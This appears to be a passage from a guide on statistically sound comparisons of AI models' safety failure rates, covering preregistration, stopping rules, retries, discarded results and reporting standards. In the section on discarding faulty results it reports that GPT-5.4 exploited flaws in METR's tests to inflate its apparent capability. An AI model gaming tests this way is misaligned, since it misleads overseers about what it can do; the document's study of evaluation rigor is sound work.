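Researchers have reused some test sets thousands of times, apparently with little harm. In 2019 Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues studied about a hundred Kaggle competitions, in which competitors could repeatedly see their scores on a public part of the test data while a private part stayed hidden. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025). *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that the ranking of image-recognition models on ImageNet also held up well on newly collected images, and calls the findings deeply surprising.

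There are several plausible reasons. Blum and Hardt suggest that many competitors check only whether their latest attempt is clearly better than their best, and so follow the Ladder without knowing it. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues that similar models make a test set last longer, for the same reason that correlated tries produce fewer false positives. Size also matters, and *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that machine learning test sets typically have at least ten thousand items.

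That last reason makes the reassuring evidence a poor guide to small evaluations. If twenty independent versions all truly fail 10% of the time, testing them on 10,000 items will make the best one look about half a point better than it is. Testing them on 120 items will make it look nearly 5 points better, an overstatement about nine times as large. Even in ordinary machine learning, where the searches are automatic, *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* found overfitting of this kind in about 40% of tuning runs.

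In a safety evaluation, the developer can usually read every harmful request and write instructions aimed at it, whereas Kaggle competitors cannot see the hidden labels. The Kaggle and ImageNet results also mainly concern rankings. A test set can rank models correctly while making all of them look better than they are, which would be misleading if the decision depends on an absolute failure rate.

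When comparing two systems, it matters whether both had the same chance to fit the test. If the developer had also rewritten A twenty times, the exaggeration in the two scores might largely cancel. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) points out that no earlier study had isolated what happens when researchers tune every competing model on the test set. In practice, developers usually tune only the new version and leave the old one with its original score.

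## Writing the plan and reporting the result

Suppose the developer has settled on a final version of B and wants a fresh comparison with A. The evaluator can write the whole plan on one page before sending any requests.

| Decision | Plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | B complies with harmful requests of this kind less often than A. |
| Direction and margin | A difference in either direction counts. The smallest gap that matters is 7.5 points. |
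| Items and order | 300 new requests from unrelated sources, in an order shuffled by a program. Both models get each request at the same time. |
| Runs per item | One for each model, at the settings users will have. |
| Scoring | People grade every answer without knowing which model wrote it. |
| Test | An exact test on the discordant pairs, with an overall false-positive rate of at most 5%. |
| Maximum sample | 300 requests. |
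| Looks | After 24 discordant pairs, declare a difference if the split is 19–5 or more uneven. After 36, declare one if it is 25–11 or more uneven. |
| Who sees the results | A program keeps the tally. Everyone else sees only "continue" or the decision. |
| Missing answers | If the server returns nothing, retry up to twice for either model. Declare a difference only if it survives counting every answer still missing against it. |
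| Faulty batches | Someone who cannot see the scores decides whether a batch is faulty, and reruns it for both models. |
| Estimate | Run all 300 requests even after an early decision, and report the gap on all of them. |

The looks follow the earlier rule for 36 discordant pairs, which has about 79% power to detect a gap of 7.5 points. If the models disagree as often as before, 300 requests have a 97% chance of producing 36 discordant pairs. The evaluator should also work out in advance what split to require if the requests run out before then. With 30 pairs, for example, the required split would be 21–9.

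If the developer wanted to claim only that B is no less safe than A, the second line would give a non-inferiority margin. Testing with a margin of 3 points would take about 1,090 requests at this rate of disagreement, even if the models are equally safe.

*Preregistration* means putting such a plan on record before collecting the data, in a way that lets others check it later. The evaluator can post it on a public registry or give it to an outside body. A developer that wants to keep the plan private for now can publish its hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if anyone edits the file. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a comparison of ways to write prompts, gives the hash of its frozen record and kept the test questions sealed until after the freeze. The hash has to appear before the results, because a hash published alongside them doesn't show when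 the evaluator wrote the plan.

### Failed runs, changed versions and discarded batches

Even with a fixed number of requests, an evaluator can in effect stop at a favourable result by choosing which results to count. In the original 120 requests, the discordant pairs split 14–5, with an exact p-value of 0.064. Dropping one of the five requests that only B failed would change the split to 14–4 and lower the p-value to 0.031.

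A time limit can remove such a request by accident, because detailed harmful instructions take longer to write than a refusal. Empty answers raise the same problem. *IatroBench* (2026) tests whether language models leave out important medical information. Its registered plan excluded empty answers and averaged the scores within each scenario. The published analysis instead used individual answers and gave GPT-5.2's empty ones a score of 4 for harm from omission. Under the registered plan, the result was significant for only five of the six models, the exception being GPT-5.2 (p = 0.08). The paper discloses this, so readers can judge the change.

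Retries can also bias a comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. In one of its sample descriptions, the evaluator generates up to three more answers to any question with a low score. This makes sense when testing the most a model can do. But if an evaluator retried only harmful answers, up to three times each, a model that complied with a harmful request half the time would fail the test only one time in 16. The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) therefore has researchers state in advance their time limits, retry limits and how they will treat malformed or refused answers.

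Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. The software in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) checked the model identifier returned after every call and aborted if it wasn't the expected one. This check catches only changes that the provider labels. Software bugs or a provider's settings can also degrade a model, and this is hard to detect from overall scores, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guide for outside evaluators.

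If model A or B changes midway, the answers from before and after the change aren't comparable, so the evaluator has to start a new comparison and report the old one. Otherwise the evaluator could use an update as an excuse to stop while B was ahead, or to start again while it was behind. A new version of an AI judge is easier to handle, because the evaluator can use it to regrade all the stored answers from both models, then report the results from both versions of the judge.

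Evaluators sometimes need to discard faulty results, and doing so can change the conclusion a great deal. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes METR's test of GPT-5.4, which first suggested that the model could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. Reviewers found that some of its successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and removing those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. An evaluator comparing two models should review both sets of results in the same way. The evaluator should also keep the discarded results, as *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a writing system, did with all its failed attempts.

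### What a reader needs to check the result

The four paired counts fit in a small table. For the original comparison, they are:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 93 | 5 |
| A fails | 14 | 8 |

Reporting only the totals is not enough. If a report said only that A failed 22 of 120 requests and B failed 13, the discordant pairs could have split anywhere from 9–0 to 22–13, and the exact p-value could be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.18.

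The report should give the planned and actual number of requests, and explain any difference. It should list every look, with the split at that point and the result that would have ended the run. If the evaluator looked only once, the report should say so, because a reader cannot assume it.

Readers also need to know how many versions of B the developer tried and whether any had already been tested on the same requests. Vaccaro's template covers this history, including the number of prompts tried and the models tested during development.

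The right interval depends on the stopping rule. For a single planned test of 120 requests, the simplest 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.5 to 14.5 points. If the evaluator could have stopped at any of the three looks under Pocock's thresholds, the interval widens to −0.7 to 15.7 points, which includes zero. The one-page plan doesn't need this adjustment because the evaluator always runs all 300 requests.

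### What the reporting standards require

None of four prominent sources of guidance on AI evaluation explicitly requires evaluators to state their stopping rule. One is the Canadian guidance, the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on a government website written for the same international network as the guide for outside evaluators. The other three are STREAM, NIST's summary of AI 800-3 (the study by Keller and colleagues), and Kaur's template for reporting tests that found no harmful answers.

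| Guidance | Number of items | Uncertainty | Conditions tried | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keller and colleagues (NIST's summary) | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| AAIMES Network | Only as part of describing the data | Yes | No | No |
| McCaslin and colleagues | Items run and items in the full test | Yes | Major variations | No |
| Kaur | Exact number, and the smallest detectable effect | Yes | No | No |

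None of them requires the four paired counts either. The omissions are partly understandable, because much of this guidance concerns one model's score on a fixed benchmark. An evaluator who always runs the whole benchmark doesn't have to decide when to stop.

The gap matters when evaluators run only part of a test. STREAM requires them to say how they chose the part they ran, and "at random" is an acceptable answer. Someone who shuffled 120 requests and stopped at 80 because the p-value had dropped below 0.05 could truthfully give that answer.

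An evaluator could complete all 22 fields of Kaur's template without revealing that a run of 100 requests with no failures was the third attempt. A model that fails 3% of requests has a 5% chance of completing one run of 100 without a failure, but a 14% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. Kaur separately recommends preregistering the sampling strategy and the decision criteria, which would cover the stopping rule if the evaluator wrote them in enough detail. NIST's summary of AI 800-3 calls on evaluators to disclose the assumptions of their statistical model, which often include a fixed sample size.

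Other guidance comes closer. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) includes preregistration and the run protocol in its reporting framework, but the cards themselves leave commitments made before a run to separate preregistration systems. The international network's guide calls preregistration best practice and tells evaluators to label each run as debugging or final, but it does not mention a stopping rule.

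STREAM also covers whether developers registered in advance what evidence would have changed their conclusions. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) found no concrete statement of such evidence in three leading developers' reports. Adding a field for the stopping rule would therefore not be enough to make developers fill it in.

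### Reading a report that omits the stopping rule

If a report uses 87 of 120 available requests without explanation, readers have reason to ask why the evaluator stopped there. The answer is often innocent, such as a spent budget or the removal of duplicates. A number that isn't round may also be the size of the full test, as with the 313 requests in StrongREJECT. A round number doesn't rule out peeking, since the evaluator in the original comparison could have stopped at exactly 80.

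A p-value just below 0.05 is another sign of peeking. Suppose an evaluator runs an exact test after every discordant pair and stops at the first significant result. Any stop within the first 30 pairs will have a p-value between 0.03 and 0.05, because the evaluator stops as soon as the split is uneven enough. When a single planned test has 80% power, only about 8% of its significant results fall in that range. But if the models are equally safe, about 40% of a single planned test's false positives fall there too. One such p-value is therefore weak evidence of peeking, and a long series of them from the same evaluator is much stronger evidence. An evaluator who looks only occasionally can also stop well below 0.05, as in the example that stopped at 80 requests with a p-value of 0.022.

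Any difference in sample size between the two models also needs an explanation. If a report gives 120 results for A and 117 for B, the missing three may be requests that a provider's filter blocked or harmful answers that someone classified as errors. With a 14–5 split, those three results could determine whether the difference is significant.

These signs cannot prove that anyone stopped because of the results, since ordinary accidents and other kinds of selective analysis produce the same patterns. A reader can ask how many requests the evaluator had planned, who could see the scores, and what happened to the missing answers, and can check much of this against time-stamped logs. If the evaluator has no logs or dated plan, the reader should treat the p-value as unverified but not assume misconduct.

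### How much to preregister

Most work on a model does not test a claim. A developer who notices that several of B's harmful answers involve role-play should be able to try new instructions right away. Registering every attempt would slow this work and produce plans that nobody reads. A strict plan can also commit an evaluator to a test that turns out to be flawed, while a vague plan can meet a registration requirement without limiting what the evaluator does. The Canadian guidance warns that overly rigid approaches can encourage gaming.

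Vaccaro, who argues for preregistration, accepts that trying fifteen prompts is not necessarily wrong. The problem is presenting the best one as if it were the only one tried. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment testing whether language models' estimates move towards a number they have just been shown. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, depending on the model, prompt and analysis.

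She also cites evidence that preregistered studies in the social sciences report smaller effects and more null results. This could be because preregistration reduces selective reporting, though researchers may also preregister different kinds of questions.

A reasonable compromise is to keep a log while exploring and preregister only the comparison that will support a claim. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) did this with models instead of test items. The researchers first tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models. On March 25, 2026, they registered the data, configurations and exclusion rules, then ran the main test on the first eligible model released afterwards, Grok 4.20. They labelled the results from five later models as exploratory.

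The final comparison of A and B needs enough new requests. The international network's guide suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. With 120 requests, that would leave 24 to 36 for the final comparison and produce about four to six discordant pairs, too few for an exact test to be of much use. The evaluator should first set aside the items for the final test, then let the developer tune on the rest.

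If a flaw appears in the plan, the evaluator can change it openly. The physics study prohibited editing registered files, so readers could always see the original predictions and criteria. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* required a new record for any repair that changed the requests, their order or the scoring.

How much the evaluator writes down should depend on what is at stake. For an internal choice between two prompts, a dated note of how many items the evaluator will run may be enough. A public claim that model B is safer than model A needs the full-page plan, and someone outside the company should have a copy before the evaluator sends the first request.
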